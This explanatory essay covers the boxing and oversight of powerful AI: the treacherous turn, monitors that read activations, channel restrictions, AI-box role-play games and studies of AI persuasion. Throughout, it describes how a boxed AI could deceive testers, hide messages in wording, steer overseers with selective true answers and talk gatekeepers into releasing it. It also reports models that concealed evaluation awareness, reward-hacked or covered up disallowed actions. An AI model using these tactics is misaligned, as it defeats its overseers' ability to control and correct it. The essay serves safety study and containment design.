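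A commenter on *Superintelligence 13* proposed making the AI work in small steps. It would stop and wait for instructions as soon as it was 99.95% sure that it had improved some objective by at least 1%. The programmers could then check whether the improvement was going in an undesirable direction before much had happened. Because the AI would need only 99.95% confidence, it would also have less reason to keep checking its work forever, like the AI that keeps recounting its paperclips. But the commenter noticed that the AI could foresee the later requests and use the early steps to prepare for them.

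Shaping has longer-lasting effects than wrongly accepting one answer, because if overseers retrain the AI badly, every later answer comes from a worse AI. Resetting is gentler. It removes whatever the AI has learned or planned since the earlier state, so the AI can't easily carry out a scheme over many conversations, but it also removes evidence unless the overseers have kept records. Shutting the AI down is the most drastic choice and, as long as the box has held, the simplest, though the overseers still have to decide what to build next.

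*Superintelligence 13* raises the worry that boxing, stunting and tripwires stall a superintelligence without providing a way to use it. It also suggests that this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI might be almost as useful as one that shared its makers' goals, if people dealt with it in the right way. Good decisions about how to use and shape the AI could make it that useful, but they require overseers who can interpret what they see and whom the AI has not talked into a decision.

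### The treacherous turn

The main difficulty in interpreting good behaviour is the treacherous turn. Bostrom introduces it with a story in the extract *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. AI systems drive trucks and fly military drones, and at first they sometimes crash into traffic or kill civilians. Accidents become rarer as engineers make the systems smarter, and people conclude from plenty of data that smarter AI is safer. A group of researchers then tests a much more general AI in a sandbox, where it also behaves better as it gets smarter. Large industries depend on further progress, earlier warnings have proved wrong, and the test results are almost perfect, so the researchers let the AI out, with disastrous consequences.

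The researchers wrongly assumed that a trend would continue after its cause had stopped operating. Early systems did harm because they were incompetent, and more intelligent systems no longer had that problem. But an AI with bad goals and enough understanding of its position has a reason to cooperate while people can still stop it, and loses that reason when they no longer can, even if its goals stay the same. Until then, it behaves just as an AI with good goals would, so its overseers cannot tell from its behaviour which kind they have.

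Testing can still be useful when some AIs conceal their faults, as an invented example shows. Suppose that of every 100 AIs a training method would produce, 60 are safe, 30 have a dangerous fault that tests expose, and 10 have a dangerous fault that they conceal from the tests. Before testing, a given AI has a 60% chance of being safe. An AI that passes must be one of the 60 safe ones or the 10 that conceal their faults, so its chance of being safe rises to 60 in 70, or about 86%. Further tests of the same kind would not change that figure, because the concealing AIs would pass them too.

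Danaher objected that the treacherous turn has implications that are hard to accept. If Bostrom is right, no amount of good behaviour could ever rule out a later betrayal, and for all anyone knows a dangerous AI already exists and is hiding its powers. The example suggests a partial reply. Good behaviour is evidence of safety, since it eliminates the 30 AIs that could not or did not hide their faults. Further good behaviour adds no evidence once the only alternative left is an AI that would behave identically to a safe one. How worried people should be at that point depends on how common concealing AIs are to begin with, and Bostrom's argument does not include an estimate of this. To learn more, people need evidence that would differ between a safe AI and a concealing one, such as how it was trained or what is going on inside it.

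An AI that had only just become clever enough to think of deceiving its makers would probably not be very good at it, so they might catch it. This is a good reason to test AIs closely throughout their development, and to hope that the idea of deception occurs to them early. The makers are less likely to catch an early attempt if abilities improve in large jumps between versions.

Two of Bostrom's variations are harder to guard against. In one, the AI does not mind being shut down, because it expects its makers to build a successor with similar goals, so it malfunctions in an interesting and reassuring way. The engineers study the failure, believe they have learned something important about AI, and place more trust in the next system. A tripwire would work perfectly here, but the overseers would still make the wrong decision about what to build next.

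In the other variation, the AI's goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and for a long time the only way it can find is to give helpful answers and earn money. Later it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would do this more reliably. If it is not yet strong enough to impose this plan, it may hide it until it is. A search for deceptive thoughts during the early period would have found none, because the AI did not yet have anything to hide.

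### Correcting faults that people can see

Retraining an AI to fix the faults that monitoring finds can make later monitoring less informative. Suppose the builders of the 100 AIs retrain the 30 with exposed faults until they pass, instead of discarding them. Perhaps 20 really improve, while the other 10 learn only to avoid the forbidden behaviour in situations that resemble the tests. All 100 now pass, and 80 are safe, up from 60 at the start. But 20 of the AIs that pass are dangerous, or one in five, compared with one in seven when the builders discarded the failures.

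The number of concealed faults has doubled even though no AI planned to deceive anyone. Training rewards whatever passes the check, and a hidden fault passes as well as a real improvement does. Similarly, pupils who see an exam paper in advance may do well without having learned the subject. The proportions above are made up, and how often this happens in practice would have to be measured.

Builders can reduce the problem by keeping some of their checks out of training. If they retrain an AI on the results of one set of tests and then examine it with a second, held-back set, they are more likely to detect a superficial correction. They have to avoid retraining on the second set when it reveals a fault, which may be difficult for a team with a deadline. It is also better to find the cause of a fault than to retrain the AI until the symptom disappears, but this requires knowing more than how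 the AI behaved.

### Reading a model's internals

An obvious defence against the treacherous turn is to look inside the AI. A system planning a betrayal has to represent the plan internally, even if it never mentions it. Bostrom was not optimistic about this, because an AI that expected people to inspect its thoughts might learn to disguise them too. But thoughts are probably harder to disguise than behaviour. The AI would have to make the plan look innocent to an observer while keeping it clear enough to use, and it might not know what the observer was looking for.

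Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and researchers can record every number a network computes as it works. These numbers are called activations, and nobody can read them directly. Interpretability researchers, who try to make sense of them, long hoped to explain networks completely by breaking them into components people could understand. Google DeepMind's team replaced that as its main aim with more practical problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's team has since made a similar change.

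One practical approach is to translate activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model to do this. The first copy turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. Training doesn't directly reward the descriptions for being readable or true, but they were readable, and they became more informative as training went on.

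Anthropic used the method to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. This matters to anyone who relies on test questions or honey-pots, since an AI that recognises a test may behave differently in it. A well-behaved model can also notice a test, so the finding does not mean that Claude was planning anything. The researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods. In a separate exercise, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately given bad tendencies, and the agents with access to the translations did better than those using other methods.

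A simpler tool is a probe, a small program that learns to recognise a particular pattern in the activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, which means earning a reward by cheating at a task instead of doing it. The researchers found a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating, which their probes can detect while the model is working. That is roughly what Bostrom wanted from a content tripwire. But researchers have plenty of examples of reward hacking to build such a detector from and none of a superintelligence preparing to turn on its makers, so they would have to hope that the signal resembled one they already knew.

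The need for such tools is growing because models are writing down less of their reasoning. Many models produce a chain of thought, a written account of their reasoning that overseers can read for signs of trouble. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the reasoning out. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also mentions attempts by Claude and other systems to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" in such cases, and the answer directly affects how to retrain it.

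Lindsey reported on 3 December 2026 that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving workable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this. These tools can catch problems that people would miss by reading only what the model writes, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That judgement is about present models, which are not known to be trying to defeat the monitors. A superintelligence that did try would presumably be harder to read.

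Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, argues that a monitor that depends on words can never guarantee to catch every violation, because a language model computes with numbers and any translation into words loses something. Mickens applies this both to reading a chain of thought and to probing activations for features that people have defined in language. Such monitors are still worth having, just as a smoke alarm that misses some fires is, but the box has to provide protection that does not depend on understanding the AI.

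Mickens suggests taint tracking, in which a computer marks all data that comes from the model and follows it through the system. The builders decide beforehand which parts of the system that data must never affect, and the rule applies regardless of the reasoning behind the output. This can keep the model's output away from the software that controls its box, but it can't track the output's influence once a person has read an answer and decided what to do.

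## How could a boxed AI influence the people who watch it?

A boxed AI has some influence on the outside world as soon as anyone looks at it. David Chalmers made this point in 2010 about his own "leakproof" proposal, in which people would watch AIs in a simulated world and release only the benign ones. He concluded that a truly leakproof world was impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI is of no use or interest to people unless it affects them somehow. They have to at least observe it, and whatever they learn is information that has left the box.

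Chalmers added that people control whether the AI gets out. Its creators would presumably keep some way to connect it to the internet or give it a body, because many of the benefits they hope for depend on this. If the AI can give them a reason to let it out, it does not need to find a flaw in the simulation. To prevent this, the creators would also have to stop information from getting in. They could not talk to the AI or let it read human writing, and they would have to remove every design quirk that might reveal something about them. Chalmers doubted that anyone could manage this, and thought that a superintelligence that wanted to leave almost certainly would.

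The point about observation can't support that conclusion by itself. A star's behavior may affect an astronomer's career without the star steering the astronomer. To steer its overseers, an AI must also be able to predict how they will react to different outputs, and have a goal that some of those reactions would serve. Chalmers argues that a superintelligence could predict these reactions because it could work out how human psychology operates, but he assumes without argument that it would have such a goal. He also thought imperfect boxes were worth having. He considered it reasonable to hope that, at least initially, people could observe systems only somewhat more intelligent than themselves without handing over control.

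*How do we align an AGI without getting socially engineered* points out that every channel researchers open to study an AI could also let the AI manipulate them, and proposes weighing the scientific benefit of each bit against its risk. An automated test that reports a whole-number percentage has 101 possible results, so it passes on less than 7 bits. A researcher who reads a 3,000-character transcript may take in up to 24,000 bits. The post concludes that, with a sufficiently capable AI, adding another interpretability tool or another researcher can do more harm than good.

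This warning is useful, but it applies mainly where the AI can control what the researchers see. A tool that reads activations the AI can't deliberately shape gives the AI little opportunity to manipulate anyone, however many bits the tool displays. The post recommends opening more channels to weak systems, where the risk is low and the lessons may carry over to stronger ones. It also acknowledges that counting bits is crude, partly because people make better judgements when they have time to think.

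### Time to plan and little to go on

The oldest argument that overseers would fail to contain a boxed AI depends on speed alone. Eric Drexler had suggested that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) replied by comparing such a machine to a prisoner locked in a house, whose masters think a million times more slowly. The prisoner therefore has years to devise advice that would set him free.

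At that ratio, five years pass for the prisoner in less than three minutes outside. If an overseer takes an hour for lunch, the prisoner has 114 years to consider the next reply. The prisoner needn't be any cleverer than the masters, so the argument should persuade even someone who doubts that a machine could have abilities beyond the human range.

Vinge called this fast but otherwise human mind "weak superhumanity" and thought it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Two weeks would be about 38,000 years for the prisoner. He also doubted that speed could replace understanding, since a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years would probably never arrive at a human insight. By the same reasoning, an AI that understood people badly would not come to understand them merely by running faster.

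Extra time also doesn't provide extra evidence. If the prisoner sends a message and the masters reply the next day, the prisoner waits more than 2,700 years to learn how they took it. Most of that time may add nothing, because the prisoner eventually has nothing left to infer from the facts already available. How much the AI could plan therefore depends on how much it could infer from the facts it had.

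Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message" puts humanity in the position of a boxed AI to persuade readers that such an AI might influence its watchers a great deal. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second, spelling out a binary message. It stops after 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half, and another arrives ten years later. Scientists slowly work out that the messages are pictures of a world with different physics. After thousands of years, they conclude that the senders are slow, not very bright, and running the human universe as a computer simulation. People study the senders' psychology, pretend to be stupid, talk them into providing internet access, and build machines in the outside world. The whole process takes humanity half a billion years, which is three days for the senders, and they never suspect anything.

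Humanity is the boxed AI in this story. The change of viewpoint works well because it gets readers who would trust a box from the outside to think of ways out of one. But the story assumes a speed ratio of about 60 billion, far beyond Vinge's million, and a single set of careless keepers. It illustrates what might be possible but provides no evidence about how likely it is.

Yudkowsky also says that, in the ideal case, each bit of data can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so 30 bits can pick out one possibility from about a billion. He suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

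In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, the computational physicist titotal replies that the frames do not contain the necessary evidence. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. A webcam would show both apples accelerating downwards but not towards each other, which is as consistent with a camera on an accelerating spaceship as with gravity. After the first few frames, each new one adds less information. To illustrate the problem, titotal asks readers to study pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both came from computer graphics programs whose code included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

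titotal seems to be right about the apple. Data can eliminate a possibility only if they bear on it, and a picture taken with the lens cap on is equally uninformative at any resolution. This gives some hope for a box whose AI has seen nothing but, say, abstract mathematics. It gives much less for an AI trained on human writing, which already knows a great deal about people. titotal concedes that a real AI would be nowhere near as constrained as the one in the example.

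Such an AI would still have to learn who its overseers are, what worries them and which of them can release it. It would learn something from their questions, and *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that people can't estimate how much.

### Getting out and getting one's way

A boxed AI may be able to achieve its goals without escaping, that is, without running or acting beyond the limits its builders set. Suppose its goal is for people to build more computer chips. It could escape and try to run a factory, or it could stay in the box and give such profitable answers that its owners build the factories themselves.

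Tripwires, Faraday cages and network restrictions guard against the first possibility. They would detect nothing unusual in the second, and the overseers would probably consider the project a great success. An AI could even become impossible to switch off while still confined. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an oracle might become so important to the economy or society that nobody would dare turn it off, whatever it did. People would still be able to use the switch, but doing so might shut down hospitals and power grids.

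A boxed AI can act only through people, at their speed, and only on the matters they bring to it. If they ask only about number theory, it is hard to see how it could get anyone to build a chip factory. An escaped AI would not have these limits, so boxing is quite valuable even if it does not remove all the risk.

### Persuading a gatekeeper

The simplest way for a boxed AI to escape is to convince someone who can open the box. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* compares the AI to a committee of extremely clever and convincing people who work together perfectly at great speed. The AI could study each gatekeeper's weaknesses and offer wealth to one and a world without hunger or disease to another. Altruistic gatekeepers would also be vulnerable, and may be the most moved by an offer to end hunger and disease.

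A careful gatekeeper could calculate whether to release the AI. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is benevolent, *B* the benefit of releasing it if it is, and *C* the harm if it is not. Release has a positive expected value only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. If *C* is a thousand times *B*, *p* has to be above 99.9%. But the AI can influence the gatekeeper's estimates of all three numbers. It may know far more than the gatekeeper about what it could achieve, and it is the source of much of the evidence about whether it is benevolent.

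When a boxed AI offers something in exchange for its release, gatekeepers can usually ask for it without releasing the AI. If the AI says it can cure a disease, they can ask for the formula and test it while the AI stays boxed. If the AI insists on being released first, that is important evidence about its motives. Someone still has to judge the formula, though, as with any other answer the AI gives.

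Threats are a weaker means of influence. A boxed AI can do little on its own except withhold answers or give bad ones, which matters only to people who depend on it. It could also threaten to punish its overseers, or promise to reward them, once somebody else had released it. But they could not enforce the promise, and the threat would give them a strong reason to keep the AI boxed.

*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* doubts that gatekeepers are as easy to persuade as exercises like Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment imply, in which the player acting as the AI sometimes won. Prison guards rarely let prisoners go voluntarily, even prisoners more intelligent than they are. The essay suggests that the players guarding the box were the wrong people for the job, because people interested in AI safety tend to think about strange scenarios and change their minds when they hear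 a good argument, habits that are useful in research but dangerous in a guard.

The comparison with prisons is imperfect because a boxed AI is kept for its advice on subjects such as medicine or engineering, and prisoners are not. Anyone who evaluates a superintelligence's answers has to be open to being convinced by them. But the essay suggests a sensible division of labour, in which the power to release the AI can be kept from the people who read its answers and given to others who never read them. To get out, the AI would then have to persuade a reader to persuade a gatekeeper, and the reader would have to do this in their own words, without further help from the AI.

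### Steering with true answers

An AI can also influence people by choosing among answers that are all correct. Suppose overseers ask for a way to make cheaper batteries, and three designs would work equally well. The AI recommends the one that requires an enormous expansion of computer manufacturing. The overseers build the battery, find that it performs as promised, and trust the AI a little more. Random checks for false answers would not catch this, because the AI's answer is correct.

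The AI can also influence people by withholding answers. An oracle that may answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined" can say "undetermined" whenever it would rather people did not know. If overseers ask about ten lines of research, all of which would succeed, and plan to fund only those that receive a "yes", the oracle can choose among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible research programmes by deciding whether to confirm each line or claim ignorance. It never has to say anything false about the research itself, and the overseers can't easily tell whether it is unwilling to answer or doesn't know, because they don't know the answers themselves.

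The overseers may still notice a pattern. An oracle that solves hard problems in every other field but is strangely uncertain about computer security deserves suspicion. The overseers can also mix in questions of similar difficulty that they have already answered, or check whether a different oracle answers "undetermined" to the same questions. These checks work best when the oracle withholds answers often and on one subject, so a single well-chosen "undetermined" would probably go unnoticed.

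An AI could hide a message in the wording of its answers. If it could phrase each of a hundred sentences in two equally natural ways, its choices could encode 100 bits that an ordinary reader would miss. The message would have an effect only if someone or something could decode it, perhaps a later version of the same AI that reads the stored answers. Restricting the format helps, because an AI that can answer only "yes" or "no" has no wording to vary. Resetting the AI helps less if the next version can read the old answers.

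Checking becomes much harder when an answer is a complicated design. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* mentions the possibility of brilliant technology with a hidden flaw that people could not detect. Testing each part separately may not reveal the flaw, since the danger may lie in how the parts interact. A machine with 10,000 components has nearly 50 million pairs, and far more combinations of three or four. Engineers manage designs of this size because the designers usually want the machine to work and arrange its parts so that others can follow the reasoning, but an AI with something to hide would do neither.

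The overseers can ask for a simpler design, or for one with a proof that it meets a specification. Both are good requests, but a simpler design may give up much of the performance that led them to ask a superintelligence, and a proof is only as good as the specification, which has to cover every kind of harm they want to rule out.

### How much a narrow channel can carry

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends restricting the oracle's output, for example to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". With three possible answers, each reply carries at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58. The total grows slowly:

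| What the overseers receive | Most it can carry |
| --- | --- |
| One answer out of three | 1.58 bits |
| A thousand such answers | 1,585 bits, or 198 bytes |
| One probability to three figures (about a thousand values) | about 10 bits |
| A thousand such probabilities | about 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes |
| One 500-word written answer | about 3,000 bytes as ordinary text |

At one byte per character, 198 bytes is enough for two or three short sentences, so a thousand questions would give the AI less room to argue its case than a single paragraph. It could not tell a moving story or adapt its tone to a lonely overseer. Answers given as probabilities each carry about six times as much information, which *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes as an added risk, though the overseers may need fewer follow-up questions.

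These figures are also upper limits, because the AI has less freedom to choose its answers when people are better able to check them. If a question has only one correct answer and the overseers can check it, an AI that wants to keep their trust must give that answer, and so can't use it to send them anything else.

The number of bits in an AI's answer measures how many alternatives it can choose between, not how much depends on the choice. "Should we release this vaccine to the whole population?" has a one-bit answer that may affect billions of people. The AI contributes only one word, after the overseers have spent years developing the vaccine and written thousands of pages about it.

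A narrow channel thus makes it hard for the AI to introduce new ideas into the world, but easy for it to choose between ideas people already have. If each question depends on the previous answer, ten questions with three possible answers each can lead to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different outcomes. The AI can't reach an outcome the overseers would never have considered, but it may be able to pick the outcome it likes best from a large set.

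The overseers can undo the limit on the AI's bandwidth without noticing. If they ask whether the first letter of the best plan is in the first half of the alphabet, and continue with similar questions, they would very slowly get the whole plan, including anything wrong with it. The limit protects them from a long message only as long as they don't request one through a series of short answers.

### Rivalry and haste

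Overseers have different goals and limited time. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* predicts that an oracle would exploit rivalries, weak institutions and ethical dilemmas more skilfully than any human could. For instance, it might give two competing departments sound arguments for their respective plans and leave them to fight over which deserved more access to the AI.

Much of this pressure would exist even if the AI did nothing to encourage it. *How do we align an AGI without getting socially engineered* predicts that overconfident managers will overrule researchers who want to keep the AI boxed. If several developers have such systems, one may wrongly believe its own is safe and release it to gain an advantage. More cautious developers would then have to choose between releasing theirs early and being too late. Vinge had similarly argued that building in rules strict enough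 to make a superhuman mind safe would also make it less capable, and that human competition would favour the more dangerous versions.

When people are already looking for reasons to relax the rules, a boxed AI can weaken containment just by being useful, without deceiving anyone. Each good answer gives them a reason to ask for the next one sooner and check it less, and a competitor who checks less will get more answers.

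*How do we align an AGI without getting socially engineered* suggests requiring more than one person to authorise important decisions and making them wait before acting. If they close the channel during the delay, even an AI that thinks a million times faster than they do can't use the extra time to give them new arguments, while they can sleep on the matter and consult people who have never spoken to it. An argument that is convincing only while the AI keeps talking will lose its force. A delay doesn't protect against an argument that still looks convincing a month later, and anyone who believes a rival is about to win will find it hard to accept.

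### What to ask an oracle

To address these problems, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) recommend, among other measures, that people ask narrow questions whose answers they can check and act on in ways they can undo. They also recommend avoiding long conversations and having independent readers examine the AI's answers.

A narrow question gives the AI fewer choices about how to answer. An AI asked "How can we improve public health?" can decide which problems and solutions to discuss, but one asked "Does this compound bind to this protein?" can only report the result. The overseers can catch lies by checking the AI's answers but, as the battery example shows, checking doesn't prevent a biased choice among true answers. They can reduce that risk by deciding beforehand what they want. If they specify the cost, the materials and the factories they are willing to build, fewer designs will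 qualify, and the AI will have less opportunity to favour one for its own reasons.

Acting reversibly limits the damage when a check fails. For example, a city can try a new traffic system in one district and return to the old one. But some information, such as how to build a weapon, can't be taken back once anyone reads it. Questions about defeating a rival company or country are especially bad ones to ask a boxed AI, because the answer is hard to test before using it, the asker is in a hurry, and somebody has a strong motive to ignore warnings.

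Long conversations let an AI learn how a particular person responds and adjust its approach. Setting the questions in advance removes most of this feedback, particularly if the overseers reset the AI between answers. Fixed questions also make the AI less useful, because a good question often depends on the answer to an earlier one. As a compromise, a different person could write each follow-up from a short summary, but the summary may carry some of the AI's influence.

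Adding readers makes the project less safe if any one of them can act on an answer or release the AI alone, but much safer if all of them have to agree. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of winning over any given reader, independently of the others. With five readers, it has about a 23% chance of winning over at least one (1 − 0.95⁵) and about a one in 3.2 million chance of winning over all five (0.05⁵).

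This explains how the 2012 paper can recommend more readers while *How do we align an AGI without getting socially engineered* describes each additional person as another point of failure. The later post also favours collective decisions. Its example of a box that might be both informative and secure is an oracle that answers only multiple-choice questions, while many experts patiently check the answers. The favourable figure of one in 3.2 million depends heavily on the readers judging independently. If five people with the same training discuss the answer, they may all fall for the same argument, and the chance of failure is then closer to 5%. Readers from different fields who record their judgements before talking to each other would be a better safeguard.

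These rules would exclude most questions about economic policy, long-term strategy or the design of the next AI, because the answers are hard to check. The overseers would then lose much of what they built the machine for. If they make exceptions, they will probably make them for the most important questions.

### Why would it want to?

Many of these routes assume that the AI cares what its overseers do. People also act on a pocket calculator's answers, but nobody worries that it cares what they buy. A critic can fairly ask how building a machine to answer questions would make it want to escape or reshape the economy.

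*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) argues that some natural ways of giving an AI goals also give it an incentive to convince its operators to do dangerous things. For example, an oracle whose goal is accuracy may seek easier questions and more computers. An oracle whose goals cover only the present question, and nothing that happens after it answers, has much less reason to manipulate anyone. Designers can try to build such an oracle, but boxing it does not show whether it has those goals.

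An AI can also influence people without aiming to. Training on people's ratings may reward flattery or false confidence as well as truth, which could push every overseer in the same direction. Such influence can still do harm, but it is less dangerous than a plan in one respect, because it will not adapt when the overseers take precautions.

*How do we align an AGI without getting socially engineered* gives the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job included testing a chatbot called LaMDA. After many conversations, Lemoine came to believe it was "a sweet kid". He shared confidential information about it with the public, invited a lawyer to represent it and complained about Google to a member of the House Judiciary Committee, and Google fired him. LaMDA was far from superintelligent and most likely had no goals, so it probably had no plan that anyone could have detected.

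## How persuasive have people and AI systems proved in tests?

Unlike Blake Lemoine, whom nobody had asked to guard LaMDA, the gatekeeper in the AI-box experiment has firmly decided to keep the AI in. Yudkowsky began the experiment in 2002 to settle an argument. People kept telling him that they could simply refuse to release a boxed AI, whatever it said, so he offered to play the AI in a private text chat and to pay them if they held out.

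### The AI-box role-play

Yudkowsky played against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let him out. The players had agreed only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours, and Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol afterwards. Under it, the gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may resist by any means, including bad logic and dropping out of character. The AI player may lie and manipulate, but may not offer the other player anything real. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it, so escaping through a trick or a dangerous blueprint doesn't count.

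Several of the game's rules take away protections that real overseers could have. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI's player can claim to provide one, and within the game it works. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the game skips ahead a week. The gatekeeper plays alone and can't consult friends or insist that the AI convince a committee. On the other hand, the AI's player is an ordinary human with a couple of hours to persuade the gatekeeper.

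Neither player may reveal what happened unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted to stop people from reading the winning argument and deciding that it would never have worked on them. That worry is reasonable, but secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether the argument would work outside the game. For example, a gatekeeper might give in because a win for the AI would make the public take AI risk more seriously, but no real gatekeeper would release a superintelligence for that reason.

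Yudkowsky later played three more games for much larger sums. He won the first and lost the other two, for a record of three wins in five. The gatekeeper he beat in these later games had deliberately ignored the money, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious reason outside the game to win. That gatekeeper still supported boxing afterwards.

Other people have repeated the game with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage describes winning as the AI against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic. Tuxedage would not publish the log, but a third party read it and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. On reflection, SoundLogic no longer agreed with the decision to release the AI, so a compulsory delay might have prevented the release.

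Two more gatekeepers then paid $300 each to play, with $750 at stake if they lost. Tuxedage estimated a 90% chance of winning one game and an 85% chance of winning the other, but lost both, according to *AI Box Experiment Update #3*. The gatekeepers had put Tuxedage's chances at 2% and below 1%. Both found the game much harder than they had expected, and afterwards they thought Tuxedage would beat an average person 80% or 90% of the time. One had studied Tuxedage's published advice to anticipate the attack. Real overseers could also prepare, but a boxed AI is unlikely to reveal its methods in advance.

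Tuxedage finished with three wins, at least one of them as the gatekeeper, and three losses. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a more recent game in which a gatekeeper who had thought defeat impossible gave in after about four hours. The opponent was a housemate, and no money was at stake. One commenter had won easily as a gatekeeper without reporting it, and wondered how many others had done the same.

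These games are not enough to estimate how often gatekeepers fail. Yudkowsky's five opponents were volunteers, most of them already interested in AI risk, and people are more likely to write about a surprising defeat than a dull victory. Even if the five had been a random sample, three wins in five would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But some people who were sure they would hold firm did not, which refutes the claim that a determined person can always just say no. It is also a good reason not to choose gatekeepers by how confident they are.

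### AI systems against expert persuaders

Experiments with AI systems have much larger samples and detailed published results, but they test an easier kind of persuasion. They measure how far a conversation changes someone's opinion, usually about politics, whereas a boxed AI would have to talk its gatekeeper out of a firm commitment.

The most demanding comparison with human experts is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics,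 did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize.

The AI systems moved opinion by roughly 13 points more than a chat about something unrelated to politics did. Every group of people did worse:

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
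| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but this produced no statistically clear improvement. Limiting the AI's speed and message length made far more difference. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the measured difference between it and the coached debaters was zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

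These results are good evidence for restricting a boxed AI's output. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and the number of claims closely correlated with how persuasive each group was. But an AI limited to short, slow messages was still as persuasive as a well-prepared champion debater, so a text terminal alone is not a strong defence.

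Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied to them. Overseers should do better than people chatting online if they check answers, but suspicion alone seems nearly useless for detecting false claims.

In the fourth experiment, the AI and 18 professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, each tried to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. So the AI's advantage extends to what people do, at least when it costs them very little.

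When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

### Where the effects are smaller

How much AI systems sway people depends heavily on the subject. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports on trials in which a six-minute chat moved support for an American presidential candidate by nearly four points out of a hundred, a large shift by political standards. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models outperformed ordinary campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) found that when researchers told a model to manipulate people,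 the effects were strong in finance, where participants also changed how they used real money, but weak or absent in health.

All of these experiments guarantee that the conversation takes place. Outside them, a message has to reach people before it can convince them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) drew this important distinction in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*.

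In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

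Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved it by 0.49 points, or 0.36 standard deviations. In a ballot on the policy, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by about 21 percentage points. The covert campaign would have shifted it by about 1 point, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

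Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity isn't the whole explanation, though, because people whose usual conversations offered more openings saw over twice as many persuasive messages as people with few openings, but were no more persuaded. The mentions were also short, at a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

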